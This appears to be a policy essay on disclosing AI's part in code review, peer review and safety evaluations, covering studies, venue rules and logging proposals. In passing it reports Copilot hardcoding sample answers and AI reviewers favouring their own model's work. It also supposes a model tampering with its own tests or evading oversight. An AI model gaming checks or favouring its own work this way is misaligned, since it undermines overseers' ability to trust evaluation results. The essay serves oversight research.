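This result is encouraging, but the study was small and the AI's mistakes were often strange. In one task, Copilot had written the sample answers directly into the program, which baffled several participants. Knowing that AI wrote the code helps a reviewer make sense of such a mistake, but current models probably make fewer of them. Most of the participants had never used Copilot, so being told that AI wrote the code may have affected them more than it would affect an engineer today.

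A larger experiment found no benefit from labelling revisions as AI-written. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision. The researchers varied whether the label attributed the revision to a person or to AI, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the revision was correct. The label had no detectable effect on how often people accepted wrong revisions or rejected correct ones, but people accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex.

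The two results may differ because the participants had different tasks. Tang's participants had to repair the code, so they had a reason to investigate it. Singh's only had to accept or reject a suggestion, which takes one click on a site like GitHub. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point, that disclosure was useful in Tang's study because reviewers had the tools and time to follow it up. If so, labelling evaluation code will achieve little at a developer whose reviewers have a few minutes per script.

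Labels can also change decisions without improving them. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) analysed decisions by 79 students and 14 professionals, who each chose between two possible fixes for each of four real security flaws. After each choice, the researchers told participants that a person had written one fix and AI the other, and let them change their minds. In fact, AI had written all the fixes.

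Participants switched 17.2% of the time when told that their chosen fix came from AI, and 6.5% when told that it came from a person. Since the labels were false, the quality of the fixes can't explain the extra switches. Students made nearly all of the extra switches. The professionals switched in two of 28 cases under each label, but there were too few of them to rule out an effect as large as the students'.

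The professionals may have had a different weakness. Everyone in the experiment knew that both fixes had passed the relevant tests. When explaining their first choice, professionals mentioned security in 27% of their answers, while students mentioned it in 49% of theirs. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals assumed the fixes were correct because they had passed the tests. A reviewer who made the same assumption about the invented scoring script would miss the fault, because AI had written the tests as well.

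### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Singh's experiment suggests that part of the problem is not specific to machines. Reviewers facing complex code were more willing to accept a wrong answer already on the screen, and there was no sign that this depended on whether they thought a machine had written it. Simpler code changes might therefore help reviewers more than labelling AI-written code would.

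Reviewers say they treat AI's work differently. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them.

| What reviewers reported | Human-written | AI-written |
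|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would count their own reasoning through critical cases as enough evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause the review because nobody clearly owns the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These answers probably overstate how much reviewers change their behaviour. Respondents considered the two kinds of pull request side by side, which made them more likely to describe a contrast, and saying you would block a doubtful change is easier than actually delaying a colleague's work. In Singh's experiment, each participant saw only one kind of label, and decisions did not detectably differ between labels.

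Developers described less careful habits in another survey, reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026). Only 25% of the 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and all but one had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Respondents who read more carefully reported accepting such code less often (a correlation of −0.53).

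Developers who use an AI tool already know where its code came from, so they would learn nothing new from a label. Three-quarters of these respondents still did not read everything. Some may have run the code first and read it before merging, which can be sensible, but the bugs respondents later found suggest that many did not read it closely enough at any stage.

None of this evidence measures how often experts miss faults in AI's work during routine reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) suggests future experiments on automation bias and fatigue in reviewers of AI-written pull requests, and on which kinds of evidence improve their reviews.

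### More code for the same reviewers

The typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024. If review hours stayed the same, each line would get an eighth of the time. Researchers at MIT and Wharton concluded that more code can't substitute for the human work of reviewing, testing and releasing it (Quartz, 2026).

Rahman and colleagues summarise studies of public projects in which many pull requests from AI agents received no human review. When people did review AI-generated code, they took more rounds than they did for human-written code. More rounds could mean that reviewers were being careful or that the code needed more correction, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of review quality.

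Review time is not a much better measure of thoroughness. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) investigates whether reviewer fatigue or excessive trust explained why inefficient AI-written code survived review. The researchers looked for a link with review time and the number of revisions, but concluded that these standard measures do not capture the effort of evaluating AI code. So even if reviews take as long as they used to, a manager can't assume that they are as thorough. The manager could check by planting a few known faults and counting how many of them reviewers catch.

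### The experiment at ICML 2026

ICML, the machine-learning conference, also received 24,661 papers in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023. It used two policies for most of these papers. The conservative policy banned reviewers from using AI, while the permissive one let them use it to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

The organisers randomly assigned the policies among a subset of papers and reviewers, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports the results. The policy made almost no difference to decisions. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rated these reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, partly because they were longer.

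Many reviewers used AI despite the ban, so the experiment compared two policies, not reviews with and without AI. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% of those under the permissive policy said they had used AI. If these respondents were typical, the choice of policy changed AI use by 69 percentage points. Dividing the half-point gap in acceptance rates by 0.69 gives an effect of AI use of about 0.7 points, which is still very small.

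A more serious limitation is that nobody knew which papers contained errors. A review can be longer and please the area chair but still miss a fault in the analysis, and human reviewers may miss most such faults. The paper cites an earlier experiment at another large conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had deliberately inserted, while GPT-4 could identify some flaws. Similar scores under the two policies are therefore weak evidence that reviewers checked the papers well under either.

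The policies also gave area chairs limited information about how a review was written. According to the survey, more than one in five reviews written under the ban involved AI, and 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy had used AI in at least one forbidden way. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers who broke AI rules they had agreed to follow.

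The *AI reviewing experiment* designed for NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, should show more about what reviewers do with AI. It compares reviewers who get little guidance on using a language model with others who get structured guidance. It logs everything they ask the model, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which group produced them.

### Whether AI reviewers can replace missing human attention

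If people have no time to read AI's work, AI could read it for them, as Anthropic's automated code reviewer already does. An AI reviewer will at least open files that people ignore. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the AI had examined the authors' code. One said that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" to find a problem that could invalidate the paper's core data.

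Someone still has to decide whether the AI reviewer is right. One scientist thought its criticism seemed correct but had not read all the code, and another used Claude Code to check a criticism. That may have been a good check, but a reader told that an expert confirmed the AI's finding would probably assume a person had read the code.

Tests by Epoch AI give a more specific reason to doubt that AI reviewers can replace people. Its researchers give models tasks from their own jobs, such as planning a research project, and grade the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. In October, the two leading models averaged 65% on the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task.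 The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

An AI reviewer that favors its own model's work could approve a flawed analysis by that model and advise against a colleague's improvement to it. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* already reported this preference in models of GPT-4's generation when they scored their own and others' summaries. Models have become far more capable since then, so waiting for better ones may not solve the problem.

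However, a model that prefers its own work may still find bugs in it. For example, it might rate its own scoring script above a colleague's and still notice that its own script rejects correct answers that appear inside a sentence. AI reviewers are therefore more useful for pointing out specific faults, which a person can confirm, than for deciding whether an analysis is good enough to support a release.

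It is still unclear how many faults an AI reviewer misses in code written by a related model. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) could not measure this because its data did not identify the models or the real defects. It proposes planting known bugs and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model or an independent one. An AI developer could run this test on its own evaluation code with fairly few resources.

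### The reviewer's expertise

Human attention is only useful if the person understands the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task and whether the session had achieved verified success, meaning success backed by firm evidence such as passing tests. Novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' still ended in verified success.

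The comparison adjusted for differences in the type and value of the work. Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else. For the invented test of breaking into networks, a security specialist with modest programming skills might therefore be a better reviewer than an excellent programmer who has never studied such attacks.

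But the study measured whether users got work done, not whether they found hidden faults. The invented scoring script could have counted as a verified success, since its tests passed and the researcher accepted it. The expertise measure is also partly circular, because Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected it. Experts also had more to check, since each prompt gave them more than five times as much text, about 3,200 words against 600.

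Using AI may also prevent people from gaining the knowledge they need to review its work. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had engineers use an unfamiliar software library. Engineers with AI help were not significantly faster than those without, and scored 17% lower on a later quiz about the library. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 93% of respondents said AI had at some point solved a problem for them in a way they did not understand at the time.

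### Sorting 100 changes

Expert reviewers are scarce, so a good label should help them choose what to read. Suppose a team makes 100 changes to its evaluation code in a month. AI helped with 80 of them, including 15 that no person has read. A reviewer has time to study 15 changes closely.

If every author honestly labels AI assistance, the reviewer can rule out only 20 changes, which leaves 80 to choose from. For an AI-assisted change, there is a 19% chance that no person has read it, compared with 15% for a change picked at random. A label reading "no person has read this" would identify exactly the 15 changes the reviewer is looking for.

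Suppose ten of the changes contain a serious fault: six of the 15 unread ones, three of the other 65 that AI helped with, and one of the 20 that people wrote alone. Suppose also that the reviewer finds every fault in the changes they study.

| How the reviewer picks 15 changes | Changes to choose from | Faults found on average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 1.5 |
| From those labelled "AI-assisted" | 80 | 1.7 |
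| From those labelled "no person has read this" | 15 | 6 |

The fault numbers are invented, and the advantage depends on unread changes having more faults. If the ten faults were spread evenly, reviewers would find 1.5 with any method. But authors who read their code presumably fix some of its faults, so unread changes should usually have more.

The narrower label would help even if many authors were dishonest. If they admitted to only five of the 15 unread changes, a reviewer who studied those five and ten others chosen at random would find about 2.8 faults on average, compared with 1.7 under a perfectly honest "AI-assisted" label.

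*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that AI-use labels on nearly every change may tire reviewers and lose their attention. A single pull request can also contain human code, AI-written code, AI-written tests and later human repairs, so a label for the whole request may hide the part that nobody read. Developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) disagreed about whether seeing a colleague's exchanges with AI would affect their reviews, but they more consistently wanted to know which parts of their own code AI had written.

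*More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a study of AI code reviewers, shows how precise such a disclosure can be. It states that an AI agent wrote the analysis scripts, calculated every statistic and drafted the paper. For one research question, AI models also sorted the reviews into categories and settled disagreements, and "no person checked these codes". The three researchers did each check 30 of the 90 code patches used in the study. A sceptical reader can therefore start by checking the categories.

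Meta has tested a different way of directing reviewers to a small set of changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to estimate which changes were likely to cause an incident, and ran a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. Some of these changes got an additional expert reviewer, and a warning appeared if the author tried to merge without resolving the risk. Reviewers and authors made more comments and revisions, and the share of changes whose final version fell below the risk threshold increased by 9.56%. Reviewing time increased by only 0.45%.

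The trial is good evidence that a team can give a few changes extra attention without slowing down much. It is weaker evidence that the attention prevented faults, because the main improvement was in the AI model's own risk score. The trial also combined the warning with an extra reviewer, so a label alone might achieve less. An AI developer could run a similar trial to compare the labels "AI-assisted" and "no person has read this", using planted faults to measure what reviewers find.

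### Provenance or checking

Some reviewers think it hardly matters who did the work if you can check the result. In 36 of the 101 explanations that mentioned who had written a fix, participants in Iannone's experiment said this had made no difference to their choice. There are good reasons for this view. A correct fix is correct whoever wrote it, people also write faulty code, and labels can trigger prejudice, as they seem to have done among Iannone's students. In Singh's experiment, the complexity of the code affected reviewers' mistakes, but the label had no detectable effect.

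The argument is strongest where checking takes little effort, as it does for computer-checked proofs. In the invented example, someone who compared a few of the script's scores with the transcripts would probably find the fault. The team would therefore do better to require that comparison for every scoring script than to argue about AI labels.

But analyses and evaluation designs often can't be checked quickly. Suppose AI had also chosen the 200 network tasks and decided to exclude 30 runs as technical failures. A reviewer would have no answer key for whether the tasks resemble what a real attacker would attempt. They could examine each of the 30 runs, but would still have to decide what counts as a technical failure. To check such choices properly, a reviewer has to repeat much of the reasoning and consider the alternatives. If that takes three days per analysis and a team produces ten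 a month, checking them all would take 30 working days a month, more than one person has.

The team would therefore have to choose which analyses to check, and knowing their provenance can help. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, so a model's high scores may be weak evidence of its judgement on other work. On Epoch AI's research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. These weaknesses would be hard to see in a polished analysis. A reviewer who knows that AI chose the method can ask what else the researcher tried. If the researcher tried nothing else, the analysis is a good one to repeat.

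## Disclosure rules and what they ask for

Reviewers can ask such questions only if they know that AI chose the method, and many conferences and journals now require authors to tell them. The rules cover what AI did in more detail than what a person checked.

### Conferences and journals

For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2025) told authors to disclose their use of language models and threatened to reject papers that hid extensive use. As Li notes, the written policy required disclosure only where AI had played a "significant role", so authors had to decide what counted as significant.

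The 2027 rules replace that judgement with a list. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* names 12 tasks that authors must disclose, including designing experiments, implementing methods and interpreting results. It only recommends disclosing another 16, such as drafting text and writing software code. The split roughly matches the views of the computer scientists surveyed, who cared more about disclosing AI use for synthetic data and translation than for code.

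The lists leave authors some choice about what to disclose. The hypothetical scoring script is software code, which authors need not disclose, but it also implements the method, which they must disclose. Neither list mentions quantitative analysis, such as calculating a success rate from marks.

Authors answer questions on the submission form and add a section to the paper. The sample wording covers the required tasks that AI did, those it did not do and those that don't apply. Surveyed computer scientists saw little need to list the tasks AI did not do, but this list makes concealment harder to excuse, because an author who hides AI use has to write something false. The sample also includes a statement that the authors "have reviewed all AI-assisted work", with a prompt to explain how. It has no alternative for authors who have not reviewed everything, so a hurried author may copy a claim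 that isn't true.

ICLR bases its penalties on its Code of Ethics, which forbids false or misleading claims and allows the conference to reject a paper. It can't investigate many statements because it received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before. It has a more practical way to check reviewers, who must submit an initial self-report written without AI. ICLR treats a large mismatch between this report and the final review as misrepresentation, and may then reject every paper the reviewer has submitted.

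Journals can also act after publication. The Committee on Publication Ethics recommended in 2025 that journals retract papers for "any form of misrepresentation", and its examples include "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence", according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. If the evidence of misconduct is inconclusive, a journal can publish a public warning about the paper, called an expression of concern. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics updates retraction guidelines* also lists unresolvable breaches of journal policy as grounds for an expression of concern.

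The quoted phrase about AI sets no threshold, so a strict reader could apply it to a grammar check. Journals are unlikely to do that when so few authors declare any AI use. Retraction is a severe penalty, but authors are therefore unlikely to face it.

Some venues have moved from bans to disclosure. In 2026, FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned authors from generating text with AI. For 2027, it allows this if they disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). A disclosure rule gives an author who has already used AI an honest way to submit the paper, whereas a ban leaves them to rewrite it, withdraw it or keep quiet about the AI. Publishers are still revising their rules, and PLOS Medicine (2026) announced its latest changes on 2 December.

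### A video to test understanding

For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to disclose substantive AI use, but not using AI for copy-editing. It suggests including a paragraph on "AI methodology" even in papers written without AI, and reviewers must describe their own AI use. AI can now help people solve important problems that they don't understand, and STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* expresses concern that such authors could not answer basic questions about their results.

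Each STOC paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video. Under the conference's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one author must appear on screen and explain the problem, the main ideas and the hardest parts of the proof. Authors may prepare their slides with AI but must give the talk themselves. The conference withdraws any paper without a video. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

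The video tests only whether an author understands the proof, which is separate from whether they are candid about using AI. An author can admit that AI found a proof they cannot follow, or understand every line and hide AI's help. The video doesn't test understanding very strictly either, because nobody asks questions and an author can rehearse a script that AI wrote.

The videos would also take time to watch. STOC listed 1,665 submissions, whose videos would run for roughly 555 to 830 hours in total. If the 99 committee members split them evenly and each video was watched once, each member would spend about six to eight hours watching.

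An AI developer could have reviewers question authors in person instead, since they work for the same company.

### A shared standard for research papers

Disclosure rules differ so much between venues that several research bodies, including the International Science Council, are supporting work on a common standard. In July, Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026) put a proposal out for consultation in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*. They plan to refine a draft "Vancouver Standard" by early 2027.

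Their proposal would require disclosure when AI "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research. Authors would decide by asking whether someone in their field would reasonably need to know about the AI use to judge the work's reliability. They would have to disclose a decision they had delegated to AI even if a person later checked it, and several minor uses could together warrant disclosure. The scoring script would clearly need to be disclosed, because it made 200 judgements that a person would otherwise have made.

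Authors would describe their AI use with 18 categories of task, including code and quantitative analysis. At present, when a paper doesn't mention AI, its authors may have used none, used it trivially, hidden substantial use or never considered the question. Under the proposal, journals could remove this ambiguity by requiring a statement from everyone, as many do for conflicts of interest. The consultation paper also lists the objections that this adds work, singles AI out as suspicious and may become pointless once everyone uses it.

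At an AI developer, "no AI" would rarely be true, so a compulsory statement there should instead list any parts that nobody has read.

| Rule | What triggers disclosure | What authors must provide | Who sees it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2027 | Any of 12 listed tasks | The tasks AI did and did not do | Reviewers and readers | Rejection |
| STOC, 2027 | Substantive use | An account of AI use, and a video | The public sees the paper, and only reviewers and the committee see the video | Withdrawal if the video is missing |
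| Journals that follow the 2025 guidance reported by Retraction Watch | Each journal decides | Each journal decides | Usually readers, sometimes only editors | Retraction |
| Proposal by Weaver and colleagues | Use that a peer would need to know about | The tasks AI did, and possibly how people checked them | Readers | Its drafters do not want it used for punishment |

The proposed standard covers only peer-reviewed articles, so it would not apply to a developer's risk report or to the work that many research organisations publish themselves. Fairless (2026) argues in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* that such organisations should disclose AI use so that readers can decide how sceptical to be. Some already report how long they spent on a question and how deeply they studied it for the same reason.

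One reader objected that this was like asking writers whether they had used Microsoft Word, since the author is responsible for the claims either way. Fairless replied that someone reading 80 pages of calculations done on a calculator that makes random errors would want to know about the calculator, even though the author had in theory checked the results.

The objection is right that AI use does not change who is responsible. But responsibility mainly determines who is to blame for an error, and a reader has to decide beforehand how carefully to look for one. The calculator example also shows that naming the tool isn't enough, because the reader needs to know how the author checked its output. If the reader knew that the author had redone every sum by hand, they could stop worrying about the calculator.

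### What AI developers have to report

Of the legal texts that bear on AI developers, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a statement about AI's part in safety evaluations. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 7.1, developers who follow the code report how a model has been used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

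Under this measure, a report on Opus 4.6 should mention that the model helped debug its own evaluation infrastructure. But the measure covers what a report's own model has done, and a reviewer needs to know which models helped test it. If an older model wrote the scoring script for a new one, that fact would belong in the older model's report, where few people judging the new model would look. The quoted passage also does not require a report to say whether a person checked the work.

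Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to have a framework for managing catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also give the authorities quarterly summaries of these risks. None of the provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote from these laws requires developers to disclose which parts of a safety evaluation AI produced. A developer might have to do so if it thought a model could tamper with its own tests, but it would make that judgement itself.

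Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer 15 questions about models that do sensitive internal work, such as evaluations and safety research. The questions include which tasks the models do and how long they work without human direction. Charnock and colleagues consider four of the questions most important, including what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

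That question comes closer to what a safety reviewer needs than the quoted legal provisions do, but it covers the code that trains models and omits the code that tests them. A developer could truthfully answer "all of them" even if nobody had read its scoring scripts. Adding evaluation code to the question would fix this.

They prefer a separate report, issued at least every 90 days, over a section in the system card, because a system card covers one release and may omit ongoing work such as evaluations. A separate report suits a regulator who follows a company over time, but someone deciding on a release needs the information beside the score it affects. A developer would therefore have to include it in both the report and the system card. Sensitive details could go only to regulators and trusted assessors.

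The proposal acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers, and that a company required to publish unflattering findings may look less hard for them.

Developers have published some of their internal rules. Charnock and colleagues mention OpenAI's policy on how employees can raise concerns, its account of how it monitors coding agents, and the 24 hours of alignment testing that Anthropic carried out before using Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company. They do not describe any of these as requiring researchers to tell a reviewer what AI did. A developer may have such a rule but not have published it.

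### Protecting people who disclose

A disclosure rule can backfire if reviewers penalise authors who follow it. Li examined 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies. All ten organisations set out what authors must do, but only the publisher Wiley stated that AI use is "not grounds for rejection", and it told authors this, not reviewers. None had a complaints procedure for authors who thought a disclosure had counted against them. Wiley also asks for the disclosure in a cover letter, which protects authors from prejudiced reviewers but keeps the information from reviewers who need it.

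Li may have misclassified at least one policy. Li lists FAccT among the venues that allow AI-generated text with disclosure, but Jacobs and colleagues describe its 2026 policy as a ban on such text. This discrepancy doesn't affect the finding that protection was missing.

Li proposes four safeguards for authors who disclose AI use. Instructions to reviewers should state that disclosed AI use alone is not a reason to reject a paper or lower its score, and should explain how to interpret a disclosure. This protection should cover every level of AI use unless the reviewer can name a specific concern about the work. Authors should also have a way to file complaints.

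Li wants reviewers to treat disclosure as evidence of the author's integrity, not as a signal about quality. This goes too far for safety evaluations, because a disclosure that nobody has read a script is useful information about the quality of the result. However, Li's third safeguard already allows reviewers to act on such a disclosure, because it raises a specific concern.

An AI developer could therefore have its managers promise not to hold a disclosure against a researcher in decisions about pay or promotion, while still letting reviewers refuse the 4% figure until someone had checked it. The check would still delay the researcher unless the company moved the deadline to allow for it.

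Academics who have signed *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review a paper if its prose seems mostly AI-generated, because they can no longer assume that the authors chose the claims and can defend them. They accept that prose is an imperfect sign of this, and want conferences and journals to find better ones.

Volunteer reviewers are entitled to do this, but the pledge favours authors who disguise AI prose over those who admit to it. A talk by the author, or a specific account of what they checked, would address the signatories' concern more directly.

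### DAISY, a form for writing disclosures

Even authors who feel safe disclosing may not know what to write. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) introduce DAISY, an online form where authors report how much AI helped with each of six activities, from brainstorming to proofreading. Authors also list which tools they used, what data they gave the tools and how people reviewed the output. DAISY turns the answers into a statement the author can edit.

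Thirty-one researchers each chose one of their own papers, wrote a disclosure without help and then used DAISY. The lead researcher checked each statement for six items: the tool, its version, where in the paper AI had helped, for what purpose, how much, and an acceptance of responsibility.

| | Written without help | DAISY, unedited | DAISY, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of items, out of six | 1.90 | 4.42 | 4.19 |
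| Statements that say where AI helped | 16% | 81% | 74% |
| Statements that say how much it helped | 13% | 74% | 71% |
| Statements that give the purpose | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| Authors' comfort with using the statement, out of ten | 6.68 | 7.16 | 8.00 |

The differences in comfort could be due to chance, but there was no sign that fuller disclosure made authors less comfortable. Fifteen of the 31 preferred the edited DAISY statement, nine preferred their own, and seven preferred the unedited version.

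Participants first wrote a disclosure without the DAISY form, after reading a definition of a good disclosure that mentioned every item except how much AI had helped. They still left out most of the items, so a form seems to work better than a written instruction. The size of the improvement is less certain because everyone used DAISY second, after some practice, and one person did all the scoring. The form also prompts authors for the same items that the researchers counted.

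One participant's statements are more persuasive than the averages. In a statement written without help, this author reported using ChatGPT for grammar and said the authors had written all the content. In the edited DAISY statement, the author also reported that AI had drafted or rewritten text in a few places and had generated or revised several figures or tables. The form apparently prompted the author to report uses that the first statement left out.

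However, a statement could contain all six items and still be false, and none of the items concerns checking. In the same author's edited statement, the authors claimed only that they had reviewed and verified all the output, which doesn't tell a reader what they did.

### A model statement for a safety evaluation

A disclosure for a safety evaluation should give the task AI did, the model that did it, how that model is related to the one under test, what a person checked and how, and what nobody checked. For the invented network test, it could read:

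> People designed the tasks. Model B wrote the scoring script and its tests, drew the chart and drafted the results paragraph. Model B is the predecessor of the model under test and comes from the same company. The lead researcher chose 30 of the 192 recorded failures at random, read their transcripts and found that five were successes. The researcher then corrected the script and ran it again, which raised the success rate from 4% to 20%. Nobody has read the script's tests or the code for the chart, and nobody has compared the other 162 transcripts with their scores.

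An assessor can tell from the sentence about Model B's origin that the two models may make the same mistakes. A reviewer can use the sentence on what nobody has read to decide where to start. The statement should appear next to the success rate in the internal report, because the people who decide on the release may read nothing else about the test.

### Burden, boilerplate and false reassurance

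Researchers might reasonably complain about the extra work. Ahmetoglu and colleagues estimate that DAISY takes five to ten minutes to complete. If a release depended on 60 scripts, statements at ten minutes each would take ten hours, which is manageable. Checking the scripts would take much longer, but a careful team should be doing that anyway. Weaver and colleagues note that some people consider describing these checks too burdensome. A developer could reduce the burden by asking for the full statement only when a test could change a release decision.

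A required statement can also turn into boilerplate, like the paragraph that appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. Templates, including the model statement above, make copying easier. The best defence is to ask for facts that differ from one project to the next. One sample statement in the proposed standard says that the authors "reviewed and edited all AI-generated content", which would fit any paper. A more specific one says that one author reran the analyses with established scripts and compared the results with the raw data. A researcher could still invent a figure such as "30 transcripts", so the reviewer should be able to ask for the hand-marked answers.

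False reassurance is harder to prevent, because even an honest statement about a careful check can make a result look safer than it is. Suppose the script had wrongly marked 12 successes as failures, just enough to hide that the model had reached the 10% threshold. A researcher who read 30 of the 192 recorded failures would have about a 12% chance of missing all 12 errors and truthfully reporting that they found none. Reading 60 would cut that risk to about 1%. Readers can estimate the risk only if the statement says how many failures were recorded and how many were checked, so "a person reviewed the scores" is not enough.

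The model statement doesn't protect against a researcher who lies, or who doesn't know that an agent also changed a second file. To catch either problem, a company needs records that its tools create automatically.

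## Records and incentives that do not depend on candour

People can fail to disclose AI use even when a declaration is compulsory. At one UK business school, 74% of students did not complete the AI declaration on their coursework cover sheets, according to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026). Some may have used no AI and assumed that the form did not apply to them, but a marker could not tell that from a blank form. If the AI tool kept a record while it worked, the marker would not have to rely on the student's honesty or memory.

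### Self-reports compared with logs

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) compares students' own reports of their AI use with ChatGPT logs. In the experiment with 211 undergraduates, one group could use any AI tool while studying an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay. The researchers gave this group a logged-in ChatGPT account and used its logs for the comparison.

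| What students used AI for | Share according to the logs | Share according to the students |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% |

The students were fairly accurate about whether they had used AI at all. Giving them access raised AI use by 66 percentage points in the logs and 61 in the self-reports. They were less accurate about whether it had written or changed their essays, which is what a reader would most want to know. The experiment allowed AI, so the students had less reason to hide it than many workers do. Some of the gap between the logs and the self-reports may come from mistakes by the language model that sorted the logged requests, or from students having a narrower idea of what counts as drafting.

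Some people forget what AI contributed to their work. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, participants had to say where each idea and sentence had come from, and they did worst when they had shared the work with AI. If AI had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than for work the participant had done alone.

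For example, if someone correctly remembers the source of 95% of their unaided ideas (odds of 19 to 1), cutting those odds by 95% would leave them right about 49% of the time. Participants also overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

A team that writes its disclosures at the end of a month-long evaluation will get some of them wrong, even if everyone is honest. Programmers who use AI often ask a tool for an approach and then write the code themselves, and this kind of mixed work confused study participants most.

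Self-reports and logs also differ in other settings. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,000 messages from 52 people to AI models and found that the people underestimated how often they asked AI to make personal judgements and decisions for them. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), logs showed that programmers who used AI typed and deleted significantly more than those who did not. In a survey, programmers clearly reported gains in productivity but were more ambivalent about other changes to their work.

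Admissions of AI use may be more reliable than denials. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked people who had just completed an online survey whether AI had helped them, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. Among participants from one recruitment site, 38.8% said it had, and the study's record of copying and pasting had already flagged nearly 90% of those people. In three groups from another site, everyone denied using AI. An employer who received the same answers would need another record to know whether to believe them.

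### Building a record for a safety evaluation

The record should begin when the researcher opens the AI tool. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a standard log for each session with an AI agent. The log would identify the software that ran the agent and, where known, the model that answered. It would list timed events in order, including the researcher's requests, the agent's replies, and each use of a tool with its result. If the log includes the model's visible reasoning, reviewers should treat that reasoning as an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer.

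Next, software links the log to the files the session produced. It calculates a digest for each file, a short string that changes if even one character of the file changes. The record for the invented scoring script would hold the digests of the script, its tests and the session log. Kainan and Hershman create this link when someone commits the code. Because some scoring scripts are never committed, a safety team should also record the digest whenever a script runs.

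The third link connects the code to the result. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) show why this matters by asking readers which of two plausible tables of test scores is real, then revealing that they made up both. They propose software that observes an experiment as it runs and records digests of the code, settings and output along with the reported numbers.

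In the invented network test, such a record would tie the 4% to the faulty version of the script. When the researcher corrected the script and ran it again, a second record would tie the 20% to the new version, and reviewers could see both. Keita and Homan's system also counts failed and interrupted runs, so an author can't quietly report only the best of ten runs, though it can't count runs the author does elsewhere.

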